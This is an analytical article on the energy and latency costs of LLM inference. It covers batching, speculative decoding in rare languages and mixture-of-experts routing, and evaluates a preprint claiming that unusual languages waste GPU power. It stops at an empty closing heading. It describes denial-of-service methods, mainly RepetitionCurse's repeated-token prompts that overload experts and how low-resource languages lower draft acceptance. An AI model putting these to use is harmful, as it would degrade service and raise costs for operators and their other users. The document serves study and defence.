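bytes read per output token = model weights ÷ batch size + KV-cache bytes per token × tokens so far

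The weights are read once for the whole batch, but each request has its own KV cache. Llama 3 8B has about 16 gigabytes (GB) of weights, and its KV cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. If a request runs alone and its prompt grows from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the data read per output token rises from 16.1 to 16.4 GB, less than 2%. In a batch of 16 similar requests, it rises from 1.13 to 1.39 GB, or 23%. Energy also depends on how long each step takes. Niu and colleagues' full model includes that time, and its estimates came within 3.73% of their measurements.

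Prefill doesn't gain from batching as decode does, because it already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 and found that as the batch grew, energy per token fell for decode but stayed constant for prefill. Their software filled shorter prompts with blank tokens to match the longest one in the batch. One unusually long prompt could therefore add work for every other prompt in the batch, although servers with continuous batching generally avoid this.

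Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a batch of 16 requests, each with 2,048 input tokens and 512 output tokens. The GPU used 1,028 J to process the prompts and produce the first output tokens, and 11,455 J in total. One output token therefore took about as much energy as 41 input tokens. At that rate, tripling the prompt length would add roughly 130 J to each request's 716 J, an increase of 18%, plus whatever the longer KV cache adds during decode.

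The ratio of output-token to input-token energy can fall much further. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.151 J per output token for Qwen 3 32B on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, with up to 512 requests in a batch. Processing one input token with that model should take about 0.03 J even if the GPU reaches its advertised peak speed while drawing 1,000 watts, so an output token uses at most about five times as much energy as an input token. Lengthening a question from 100 to 300 tokens would add about 6 J to a 300-token answer that takes 45 J. This increase of about an eighth is proportionally larger than on the A100, but still only a few joules.

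Long answers also reduce how many requests fit in memory at once. In Chung and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 32B wrote 11 times as many tokens when reasoning through problems as in ordinary conversation, but used 23 times as much energy per response. The reasoning tasks allowed at most 128 requests in a batch, compared with 512 for conversation.

### A slowdown larger than the square

Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, report a far larger slowdown than these measurements suggest. They wrote the same sentences in two spelling systems and ran both through mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models. One spelling took about 3.4 times as many tokens per word as the other, and speed fell from 3.8 sentences per second to 0.23, a slowdown of 16.5 times. They attribute this to how the computation for attention grows with the length of the text.

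Attention can't account for the reported slowdown. With 3.4 times as many tokens, a model that did nothing but attention would take 11.6 times as long (3.4 squared), which is still less than the reported increase. The paper's own token counts give increases of 2.9 times for one model and 3.3 for the other, which makes the shortfall larger. Attention is also only a small part of the computation at this length. A 20-word sentence has about 137 tokens in the spelling that produces more tokens, and in a model with mBERT's dimensions (12 layers and a width of 768), attention adds about 3% to the other operations. The prefill formula predicts a slowdown of roughly 3.3 times.

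Something else must have added work or waiting time, possibly the way Dixit and Dixit scored the sentences. Models of this kind learn by guessing hidden tokens, and a common way to score a sentence is to hide each token in turn and run the model once for each. With three times as many tokens, the model would run three times as often, and each run would take about three times as long. The slowdown would then be close to the square of the increase in tokens, with hardly any contribution from attention. Dixit and Dixit do not state whether they timed such repeated runs, but at 0.23 sentences per second, each sentence took more than four seconds, which is very slow for a single pass through such a small model.

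Padding or a shortage of memory could also have contributed, but Dixit and Dixit do not report the hardware or batch size. One version of the text may also have contained more errors than the other, because converting the text to the other spelling and back left about 31 character errors per 100 characters.

Whatever the cause, the figure of 16.5 doesn't apply to chatbots. mBERT and XLM-R process a whole sentence at once and don't generate text, so they have no decode phase and no TTFT. The experiment is good evidence that spelling can triple the number of tokens, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how much a request to a modern language model would slow down.

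### Why time to first token is a poor guide to energy

The GPU uses most of its energy after the first token appears. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' batch of 16 requests, it had used only 9% of the batch's total energy by the time the first tokens appeared. Measuring time to first token (TTFT) alone would therefore not distinguish an answer that stopped after ten tokens from one that ran to 512.

Time and energy can even move in opposite directions before the first token. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave a small Llama model on an H100 one prompt of 512 tokens, and then four such prompts together:

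| Prompts in the batch | Time to first token | Total energy | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 ms | 6.0 J | 6.0 J |
| 4 | 28.7 ms | 9.3 J | 2.3 J |

When four prompts ran together, each user waited 14% longer than with a single prompt, but each prompt used 61% less energy. Most of the energy for a single prompt went to keeping the GPU powered with the model loaded, and the four prompts shared that energy use.

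Prefill also uses more energy per second than decode. An H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model drew about 559 watts while working towards the first token, but averaged 273 watts over a complete request with a 128-token answer. When Delavande and colleagues stored the model's numbers less precisely, prefill became up to ten times faster, but its energy fell by a factor of four at most because the GPU drew more power.

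A short delay also takes very little energy. Suppose extra input tokens postpone the first token by 50 milliseconds on an A100 drawing 300 watts. That uses about 15 J, roughly what the same GPU needs to generate nine output tokens. If the answer is nine tokens shorter, the request uses no more energy than before. A rise in TTFT like the one Caria reports could therefore accompany higher or lower energy use, depending on what caused the delay and how long the answers were.

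## Does each token cost more when the text is unfamiliar?

In a dense model, a token of Grecanico requires as much computation as a token of English. Some servers, however, use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts tokens ahead of a large one. These predictions fail more often in languages with little training text, so each token of the answer takes longer. Uneven workloads in mixture-of-experts models and changes in GPU power draw could also increase the time or energy each token takes, but the evidence so far comes from artificial inputs, not natural text in rare languages.

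### Why confusion costs nothing in a dense model

The number of operations in the prefill formula depends on model size and prompt length, but not on what the tokens mean. The same holds during decode.

After the last layer, Llama 3 8B computes a score for each of the 128,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. One score may be far above the rest in a familiar sentence, while thousands may be close together in an unfamiliar one. The model does the same number of multiplications in both cases, because it can't do extra computation for a token that is hard to predict. An unfamiliar language may still increase the total computation by leading to an answer with more tokens.

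A 200-token question in Farsi should take as long to process as a 200-token question in English on the same server. Prefix caching makes little difference, because a new question isn't in the cache in either language. If one still takes longer, the cause must be the serving software or the hardware.

### How speculative decoding works

Because memory speed limits decode, checking several tokens in one pass through the large model takes little longer than generating one: the GPU fetches the weights only once. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this in rounds:

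1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, one after another, and records the probability q that it gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in one pass and computes its own probability p for each.
3. Going from left to right, the server keeps a token if p is at least as high as q. If p is lower, it keeps the token with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and all the later ones, and draws a replacement from an adjusted version of the large model's probabilities. If it rejects nothing, the large model supplies one extra token.

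The adjustment in the last step gives the text the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so bad drafts waste time but don't lower the quality of the answer.

How often the server keeps a draft depends on how closely the two models agree. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chance of keeping a drafted token is the sum of the smaller value in each pair: 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The standard formula for the speed-up is:

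f = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

Here f is how many times faster the server generates text than it would without drafts. The acceptance rate α is the chance that the server keeps a drafted token, given that it kept the ones before it. γ is the number of tokens drafted per round, and c is the time for one pass of the draft model divided by the time for one pass of the large model.

Dividing 1 − α^(γ+1) by 1 − α gives the average number of tokens that a round produces. The other factor, γc + 1, is the length of a round, measured in passes of the large model. With four drafted tokens (γ = 4) and a draft model that takes a tenth as long per pass (c = 0.1), every round lasts 1.4 passes:

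| Acceptance rate | Tokens per round | Speed-up | Time per token, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 3.03 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 3.36 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.3, drafting barely speeds up the server, and below about 0.29 it slows the server down. Most of the extra time in the last column comes from losing the speed-up that drafting gives English text. Only the part below a speed-up of 1 is a slowdown compared with a server that doesn't use drafts. This distinction matters little to an operator who bought hardware based on the English speed. With these settings, even a language in which every draft failed would take at most 3.4 times as long per token as English text at an acceptance rate of 0.8.

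If the model answers in the user's language, the tokenization premium multiplies the slowdown. For example, if a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same answer, and the acceptance rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, each token takes 2.36 times as long and the whole answer takes 4.7 times as long to decode.

### The language gap in acceptance rates

Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, compared English with Japanese, using the smallest GPT-2 model to draft tokens for the largest. The server kept 62.5% of the drafted tokens in English and 54.5% in Japanese. With the settings in the table above, this gap would make a Japanese token take about 15% longer to generate than an English one.

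They found larger gaps when two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems in several languages. They report a disparity of up to 65% between English and Japanese, the slowest language, and a speed-up 60% lower in Telugu than in English. These percentages are unclear because the accompanying chart shows acceptance rates, not speed-ups. If the Telugu figure does describe speed, an English acceptance rate of 0.8 would have to fall to about 0.26 in Telugu with the settings above, low enough for drafting to slow the server down.

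To estimate how well the draft model knew each language, Sandler and colleagues had it generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted how many were in each language. Languages that appeared less often got smaller speed-ups.

Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer languages in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*. Nine were low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. They ranged from Tamazight, with about 1 megabyte in a large public collection of web text, to Nepali, with 27 gigabytes. Chinese, one of four high-resource languages in the comparison, has 2.7 terabytes. The models translated English sentences into each language and wrote short stories in it, with at most 128 tokens per answer. Paudel and colleagues measured acceptance rates, timed each model's passes on H100 GPUs and put the results into the formula above.

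A 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, drafting with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, had a speed-up factor only just above 1 in most of the low-resource languages. In translation, the speed-up was considerably larger for high-resource languages, but the results for stories showed no clear trend. Paudel and colleagues suggest that two models trained on plenty of text converge on the same few good translations of a sentence, whereas a story can continue in many ways in any language.

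The second pair, Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, had higher acceptance rates but speed-ups around or below 1, so drafting often made generation slower. The main reason is that the draft model is too large compared with the model it serves, rather than that the languages are rare. If a draft pass takes a third as long as a pass of the large model and the server drafts two tokens at a time, drafting only speeds up generation above an acceptance rate of 0.46. An operator who tested this pair in English would probably notice the problem and switch drafting off. The Qwen result is more relevant to an attack because that pair performs well in the languages an operator is likely to test.

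Both studies used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Results for a commercial service could differ in either direction, because its draft model may have been trained on more languages, but its large model may also outperform the draft model by a wider margin.

A mathematical result from Sandler and colleagues shows why the rarest languages are hard to predict. They measure each model's error as the average distance between its probabilities and those of real text in the language, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the draft model's error is at least as large as the large model's, then:

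acceptance rate = 1 − draft model's error, give or take the large model's error

If the large model handles a language well, with an error of 0.1, and the draft model has an error of 0.5, the acceptance rate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In a language that neither model handles well, the errors might be 0.5 and 0.6. The acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, because the models may disagree completely or make the same mistakes. Speculative decoding should therefore lose efficiency most reliably in languages that the large model handles well and the draft model doesn't. A repetition loop would probably take little compute per token, since even a weak draft model can predict a repeated phrase.

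Both studies also measured output written in the language being tested. When a model answers a rare-language question in English, the draft model predicts English tokens, so the acceptance rate may stay close to normal. Neither study tested this case, although models often switch to English when prompted in a language they handle poorly.

Lower acceptance raises both the time and the energy per output token. Each round takes the same computation whether the server keeps or discards the drafts, so each token uses more energy when a round produces fewer of them. In the example above, a fall in acceptance from 0.8 to 0.3 would multiply both time and energy per token by about 2.36. The energy figure is an inference from the method, as neither study measured energy. The damage could be greater on a busy server, because the formula assumes that the GPU has spare capacity to check several tokens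 at once. When it doesn't, the discarded tokens take computing time from other requests.

Drafting starts only after the model has processed the prompt, so a low acceptance rate can't explain much of the rise in time to first token (TTFT) that Caria reports.

Operators can also reduce the gap. Paudel and colleagues replaced the draft model with a table that predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from existing text. The table's guesses were much worse, but looking them up took almost no time. With c close to zero, the speed-up can't fall below 1 however many guesses fail. For the Llama pair, the table was nearly always faster than the best draft model, even after that model had extra training. Training the draft model on translations raised acceptance for translation in every language but often lowered it for stories.

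### How uneven routing makes GPUs wait

A mixture-of-experts model also does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token. In each layer, a small network called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses eight experts in each layer, whether the text is in English or Grecanico.

Delays can arise when the experts are on different GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each on its own GPU, and the server is processing 1,000 tokens that each need two experts. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each GPU processes 250 of them. If it sends every token to the same two experts, two GPUs process 1,000 tokens each and the other six sit idle. All eight must finish before the next step can start, so the expert work in this layer takes four times as long.

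Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepetitionCurse*, give a general limit for this delay:

largest slowdown of expert work = number of GPUs × (the smaller of k and the experts per GPU) ÷ k

Here k is the number of experts that each token uses. Mixtral-8x7B, which has the layout in the example, has a limit of 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs has a limit of 8, because each GPU holds 16 experts and all eight that a token needs could be on the same GPU. If those experts are on different GPUs, the load stays fairly even although the tokens use only a few experts.

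### RepetitionCurse and its repeated tokens

Huang and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose with prompts that repeat one token many times. The router chooses experts based on the model's internal representation of each token. Identical tokens have almost identical representations, so nearly all of them go to the same few experts.

They tested 13 models on up to eight A800 GPUs, and some of the models on 16 and 32. The ordinary prompts were real user requests of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, processed in batches of 16,384 tokens. They then replaced half or all of these requests with attack prompts. This is how much TTFT rose for five of the models on eight GPUs:

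| Model | Half of the batch is attack prompts | The whole batch is attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 148% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 91% |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | 22% |

*RepetitionCurse* reports that 13 models on eight GPUs slowed by 20% to 148% when attack prompts filled the whole batch. (Its introduction puts the lower end at 29%, but the abstract says 20%, and the detailed results show three models slowing by only that much.) Eight of the models slowed by 20% to 29%. The largest slowdowns were in four versions of Mixtral, an older design with only eight experts per layer. When attack prompts filled half the batch, the range was 7% to 65%.

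Spreading a model over more GPUs makes it more vulnerable. TTFT for Qwen3-30B-A3B rose by 115% on 32 GPUs, compared with 22% on eight.

Huang and colleagues also sent prompts to eight commercial services, at a low rate to avoid disrupting them. Average TTFT was roughly two to seven times as long for the attack prompts as for ordinary ones. Expert imbalance alone can't explain the 4.9-fold rise in the average for Mixtral-8x7B, because it can lengthen that model's expert work at most fourfold. However, the measurement was noisy and the true ratio may be lower. Queues could have contributed, and outsiders can't see how a commercial service arranges its GPUs.

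Huang and colleagues call these prompts out of distribution, but the prompts repeat one token, whereas a question in Farsi or Grecanico contains many different ones. In the same study, ordinary text from a collection of long documents spread fairly evenly over Mixtral's experts. The natural text closest to the attack might be in a script that the tokenizer splits into single bytes. Every N'Ko letter takes two bytes and the first is always the same, so almost half the tokens in N'Ko text are identical. The rest vary, and each token's representation depends on its neighbours, so any imbalance should be much weaker than with one repeated token. Huang and colleagues did not test such text.

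The extra delay should increase energy use, but by a smaller proportion than it increases time. The GPUs perform the same number of operations as before, but those that are waiting still draw some power. *RepetitionCurse* reports only the delays, not energy use.

### How models route low-resource languages

Three studies show that natural text in some languages uses fewer experts than English, at least in parts of the model. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested four models on translations of the same texts. They picked 500 random pairs of tokens from each text and counted the experts each pair shared. The overlap was generally higher in other languages than in English, and highest in the languages with the least training text. The difference was greatest in the last layers.

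In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Hebrew. They measured how evenly each layer of two models used its experts, expressed as entropy in bits. With 128 experts, perfectly even use gives 7 bits, and using only 32 of them equally gives 5. In most layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, entropy stayed between about 5.0 and 5.5 bits for both Hebrew and English. In the final layers, it dropped sharply for Hebrew, to well below the English level.

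Japanese showed nearly the same drop, so the effect is probably not specific to rare languages. Bar Joseph and colleagues treat Japanese as underrepresented in the training data, but *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as high-resource in an analysis of the same model family. The drop also depends on how developers train the model. After further training on a mixture of Hebrew and English, the second model, Nemotron-3-Nano, used its experts more evenly for Hebrew than for English.

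Chen and colleagues looked for experts that are used mainly for one language. Swahili and Bengali relied on such experts more than German or Japanese did, mostly in the early and late layers, but English and Chinese had the most. A language with its own experts therefore doesn't necessarily overload a GPU, since the tokens of a language with many such experts can still be spread widely.

All three studies measured routing and accuracy, but none timed a request. *RepetitionCurse* allows a rough estimate of the delay. Repeated tokens slowed Qwen3-30B-A3B by 22% on eight GPUs, with an imbalance in all 48 layers. If Hebrew caused an equally severe imbalance in only the last four layers, the slowdown would be about a twelfth of that, or 2%. On 32 GPUs it would be about 10%. The real effect is probably smaller, because Hebrew text varies from token to token and a server usually processes it in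 a batch with other requests.

Using only a few experts could even save time during decode. If all the requests on a single GPU need the same experts, the GPU has fewer weights to fetch at each step. A rare language may therefore slow a mixture-of-experts model or speed it up, depending on the phase and the number of GPUs. Expert imbalance can't explain Caria's results, because Llama 3 is a dense model.

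### Power draw that depends on the numbers

The hardware itself is the last possible source of extra cost. A GPU uses energy whenever its transistors switch between 0 and 1. More of them switch when the numbers being multiplied keep changing than when they stay the same, so two calculations with the same number of operations can draw different amounts of power.

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) measured the power an A100 GPU drew while multiplying square matrices with 16,384 rows. The GPU drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and about 398 watts, or 67% more, when the entries were random. The calculation also ran about 4% slower with random entries. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) varied the distribution of values in the matrices, the similarity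 of their bits, the placement of values and the share of zeros. According to a summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), power changed by nearly 40%, while running time in the main tests on an A100 stayed the same to within microseconds.

Time can change as well. Tao and colleagues ran two kinds of matrix multiplication on a B300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, and changed only the values of the weights:

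| Weight values | Multiplication for a group of experts | Multiplication for a dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| All the same value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

They suspect that varied numbers push the GPU to its power limit, causing it to lower its clock speed. But they recorded neither power nor clock speed in this test, and the results come from a single run with five timed repetitions per case.

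None of these experiments involved language, which probably has a much smaller effect. The large differences were between matrices of varied numbers and matrices of zeros or identical values. On the B300, time differed by only 2% and 4% between the two random distributions. A model's weights are also the same for every prompt, so changing the language changes only the values that the weights multiply, and those values vary from token to token in both English and Farsi. An A100's power draw also has little room to rise, since Bhalachandra and colleagues' random matrices already brought it within a few watts of the 400-watt limit.

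Even a large change in power during prefill would make little difference to the energy used by an ordinary request. At the estimated 25 to 30 joules for 2,048 tokens on an A100, prefill for a 300-token prompt takes about 4 joules. If unfamiliar text raised that by 40%, it would add less than 2 joules, compared with about 510 joules for generating a 300-token answer. An effect during decode would matter more because decode uses most of the energy, but the GPU spends much of that phase fetching weights, which are the same in every language.

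We also don't know whether any effect would raise or lower power use. A rare language could produce more varied values than English, or more uniform ones that need less power. To find out, researchers would have to run prompts in both languages with equal numbers of tokens, fix the length of the answers and record the GPU's power and clock speed throughout.

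## What did the experiment with rare languages find?

In Giovanni Battista Caria's experiment, Llama 3 took about 60% longer to begin answering questions in unusual languages than in familiar ones, but it finished its answers slightly sooner. The delay may be real, but the experiment can't show that language caused it. The preprint's largest energy figure depends on answer length and on how long the model is idle afterwards, not on the question's language.

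### The design and the proposed mechanism

Caria ran Llama 3 on his own Ollama server and sent nothing to commercial services. After two warm-up queries, he measured ten queries in each language. The unusual languages were Grecanico, Farsi and Pugliese Stretto, a dialect of southern Apulia. The baseline was 30 queries in familiar languages, including Italian.

*AI_Bleeding* gives two reasons why unusual text should require more computation. The first is its higher token count, which does add a little work. The second concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Caria argues that tokens from poorly documented languages fall in sparsely populated regions of the embedding space, where the model fails to match them to familiar patterns and so computes more.

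The argument about embeddings conflicts with the fact that a dense model like Llama 3 does a fixed amount of computation per token. The tokenizer also splits Grecanico words written in Latin letters into fragments that occur in Italian or English.

### Slower to start, sooner to finish

*A Referee Report on AI_Bleeding* quotes these averages from the preprint:

| Measure | Baseline | Unusual languages | Change | p-value |
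|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT | 595.4 ms | 951.6 ms | +59.8% | 0.036 |
| Total time | 40,272 ms | 37,796 ms | −6.1% | 0.398 |
| Total time per output token | 201.36 ms | 207.06 ms | +2.8% | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if language had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result with a p-value below 0.05, but Caria tested five measures, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The 2.8% increase meets this threshold, but the 59.8% increase that leads the preprint's announcement does not.

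Dividing total time by time per token gives the average length of the answers:

- Baseline: 40,272 ÷ 201.36 = 200.0 tokens
- Unusual languages: 37,796 ÷ 207.06 = 182.5 tokens

The baseline answers averaged exactly 200 tokens, so Caria probably capped answers at 200 and every baseline answer reached the cap. Some answers in the unusual languages must have stopped earlier. Such a cap would have prevented the experiment from testing whether an unfamiliar language makes the model write more, which is potentially the most expensive effect.

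The same figures show why total time fell:

| Change from baseline to unusual languages | Effect on total time |
|---|---|
| About 17 fewer output tokens | −3.46 s |
| Longer wait for the first token | +0.36 s |
| Slower generation of the remaining text | +0.63 s |
| Total | −2.48 s |

The fall in total time doesn't show that unusual languages use less computation, although the critique treats it as a refutation of Caria's claim. A difference of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.398). Still, total time is the measure closest to Caria's claim of "disproportionate" GPU use, and it doesn't support that claim.

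Shorter answers explain little of the 2.8% increase in time per token. The critique also dismisses this increase, because total time fell and the ratio rose only because there were fewer tokens. That arithmetic is correct, but at the baseline's speed and TTFT, shortening an answer from 200 to 183 tokens raises the time per token by only 0.14%. The longer wait for the first token adds about 1%, and the remaining 1.7% looks like slower generation.

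If Caria calculated the ratio for each answer and then averaged the ratios, a few very short answers could account for most of that remainder. In a ten-token answer, a wait of 952 milliseconds adds about 95 milliseconds per token. The p-value of 0.006 therefore doesn't establish that the GPU worked harder on each token.

### The critics and their quotations

Lee Sharks, Nobel Glas and Talos Morrow published the critique on a blog nine days after the preprint appeared. They also have a dispute with Caria over his title. In *Semantic Exhaustion Is Not GPU Exhaustion* (2026), they lay claim to the term "semantic exhaustion", which they had defined in January as the loss of a community's or an archive's capacity to produce new meaning. Caria uses it for the exhaustion of GPU resources. The critics complain that the preprint had no persistent identifier when it appeared, but its record on Zenodo,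 an archive that issues them, bears the same date. Their summary, *AI_Bleeding, Tail-Pruning, and the Misuse of Semantic Exhaustion* (2026), carries a notice that they intend it for AI training data. (They attack the preprint's proposed language filter separately, in *The Threat Model Is Backwards* (2026).)

None of this affects the timings, and the critics appear to have quoted the tables accurately. The averages for the three unusual languages combine to exactly 951.6 milliseconds, the percentages match the values beside them, and the main figures agree with those in the preprint's abstract.

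### Was the delay a cold start?

The critics' most damaging objection rests on Caria's own follow-up test. He repeatedly sent prompts of different lengths, up to 1,736 tokens. After the first run, the time to first token settled at 314 to 337 milliseconds regardless of length. Caria concluded that cold starts (delays while the system gets ready) had inflated the earlier averages. The critics argue that the same correction would remove the 59.8% increase, because he collected the main results after only two warm-up queries.

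However, the steady times in the follow-up are suspiciously short. If Caria used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, processing a prompt of 1,736 tokens takes about 28 trillion operations. Doing that in a third of a second requires a GPU capable of at least 84 trillion operations per second, which should generate far more than the five tokens per second that Caria's total times imply. More likely, Ollama reused stored results from the first run instead of processing the prompt again.

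Banterhearts' *Technical Report 127* (2026), a self-published set of measurements on a laptop GPU, shows the same pattern. After three warm-ups, the first measured run on Ollama was much slower than the rest in all 21 combinations of model and prompt length. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Target prompt length (tokens) | First run | Typical later run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70 ms | 9.0 ms |
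| 4,096 | 492 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 32,768 | 4,105 ms | 13.4 ms |

Probably only the first run processed the whole prompt, presumably because the warm-ups used different text. The report instead attributes the slow first runs to memory that Ollama allocates on first use. But processing about 30,000 tokens in 13.4 milliseconds would take roughly 7 quadrillion operations per second, more than 20 times the peak speed of an A100. First-run times also grow almost in proportion to prompt length, as prefill time does.

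A post on the LiveKit developers' forum, *Gemma-4-31B TTFT on shared gateway (~400ms floor) vs self-hosted (28ms), same checkpoint*, reports how repeating earlier text affects the time to first token (TTFT). On a private server, the TTFT was about 864 milliseconds for a new prompt of 5,500 tokens and 67 milliseconds for a prompt that repeated 9,000 tokens of earlier text.

Real users' questions are usually new to the server, so a test that repeats prompts can understate the work those questions require. Caria's follow-up therefore doesn't invalidate his main result. Cold starts could still have distorted the comparison, but only if they delayed the unusual-language queries more than the baseline ones. That depends on the order in which Caria sent the queries, which the critique doesn't cover.

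The spread of the times also makes a simple cold start unlikely. Grecanico queries averaged 1,341.5 milliseconds, 746 above the baseline, with a standard deviation of 875. One or two slow runs among ten, which the critics suggest as the cause, would not explain these figures. If the other eight queries had taken 595 milliseconds each, two slow ones could have raised the average by at most 415 milliseconds without pushing the standard deviation above the one Caria reports. At least half of the ten queries must have been slow, so the cause must have recurred, as it would if the model had to reload several times or another program was using the GPU.

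Token count is another candidate, but it doesn't fit well either. Caria fitted this formula to the first runs of the follow-up, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt:

TTFT in milliseconds = 292.9 × n^0.196

Under the formula, doubling the prompt's length multiplies the wait by only 1.15. The answer to a Farsi question with twice as many tokens as the baseline should therefore start about 15% later, but the measured difference was 53%. A Grecanico prompt would need 63 times as many tokens as the baseline to account for its delay. The formula is a rough guide because it rests on five data points, and the critics rightly object to applying it to prompts of 32,768 tokens, a use Caria himself calls "informative rather than predictive". But it is the preprint's own estimate of how length affects the wait, and it leaves most of the Grecanico delay unexplained.

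### Ten queries per language

The critics also object to the large spread in the results. They describe it as larger than the average, which is wrong: the standard deviation is about two thirds of the average for both Grecanico and Farsi. A large spread doesn't invalidate a comparison, but it makes ten queries a very small sample. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the quoted averages and standard deviations:

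| Language | Average TTFT | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grecanico | 1,341.5 ms | 875.0 ms | 720 to 1,970 ms |
| Farsi | 908.4 ms | 612.2 ms | 470 to 1,350 ms |

The baseline average of 595 milliseconds falls inside the interval for Farsi, so the Farsi queries alone don't show a clear delay. Grecanico accounts for about 70% of the difference between the groups, and without it the increase drops from 59.8% to 27%.

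Queries in the Apulian dialect averaged 604.9 milliseconds, only 1.6% above the baseline. This small increase is a problem for Caria, who chose the dialect because it barely appears in writing. He suggests that Llama 3 learned enough about southern dialects from Italian text that nobody had labelled as dialect, and he concludes that the effect depends on the model. The critics are right that he offered this explanation after seeing the result and measured nothing to support it, but ten queries are too few to rule out a moderate delay.

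Caria's explanation about training data is easy to test without timing anything. Levchenko, in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, separates the number of tokens a text needs from surprisal, which measures how poorly the model predicts them. If Llama 3 predicted Apulian text much better than Grecanico, the explanation would be plausible, though poor prediction doesn't slow down a dense model.

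Caria's preprint acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including the short warm-up, the use of a single model on a single machine, the result for the Apulian dialect and the lack of any energy measurement. The critics fairly object that the abstract omits these limitations. Caria doesn't appear to have published a reply, and the Zenodo record still shows version 1.1, which predates the critique.

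### Where 17.56 watt-hours per kilobyte comes from

The preprint's highest amplification factor, 17.56 watt-hours per kilobyte sent (Wh/KB), applies to an Ollama server that anyone on the internet can use without logging in. *New preprint*, the online announcement, gives the conditions as a request of about 3 KB, an answer of 4,096 tokens, and a model that stays in memory for 300 seconds. The critique quotes a second value of 0.26 Wh/KB for an answer of 80 tokens.

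A simple formula reproduces both values closely:

amplification factor = power × (output tokens × seconds per token + idle seconds) ÷ (3,600 × kilobytes sent)

The power is 150 watts, which Caria assumed. The main experiment gives about 0.2 seconds per token, and a request of 2.65 KB fits best:

| | 80 output tokens | 4,096 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time generating | 16 s | 819 s |
| Time idle in memory | 0 s | 300 s |
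| Energy at 150 watts | 0.67 Wh | 46.6 Wh |
| Energy per kilobyte sent | 0.25 Wh/KB | 17.6 Wh/KB |

The formula for the amplification factor doesn't include how familiar the language is, so an English request of the same size would have the same factor if it led to an answer of the same length. Dividing by kilobytes lowers the factor for Farsi, whose letters take two bytes each, because the same question needs a larger request than in English. The figure of 4,096 is only an output cap in Ollama, so the answer may be shorter. In Caria's main experiment, answers in the unusual languages were shorter than the baseline answers.

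The critics attribute 99% of the highest value to output length, but about 27% of it comes from the idle time. Counting that time is questionable because Ollama's five-minute default applies after any request, including a harmless one in English. If the 80-token answer also included those 300 seconds, its value would be 5.0 Wh/KB instead of 0.26, and the long answer would use 3.5 times as much energy as the short one instead of 68 times. When requests arrive in quick succession, the GPU idles for five minutes only once, after the last request. A GPU that is only holding a model in memory should also draw much less power than one that is generating text.

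The assumed 150 watts may be too high even during generation. At 0.2 seconds per token, it implies 30 joules per output token, compared with 1.72 on the A100 that Wang and colleagues tested. Caria's machine was unusually slow, at five tokens per second. The laptop GPU in the Banterhearts measurements generated between 47 and 163 tokens per second on Ollama, though with smaller models. Part of Caria's model may have run on the computer's main processor, which would have left the GPU idle much of the time. The critics note that a single command would have shown the GPU's actual power draw. The preprint's claim that the yearly waste is comparable to the consumption of 1,300 European households also relies on the 150-watt assumption.

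The announcement also mixes up the two values. It says that 3 KB of requests use as much energy as 5% of a phone charge. At 17.56 Wh/KB, 3 KB would use 53 Wh, enough to charge a typical 15 Wh phone battery three and a half times. The 5% figure matches the lower value, 0.26 Wh/KB.

### How to test the claim properly

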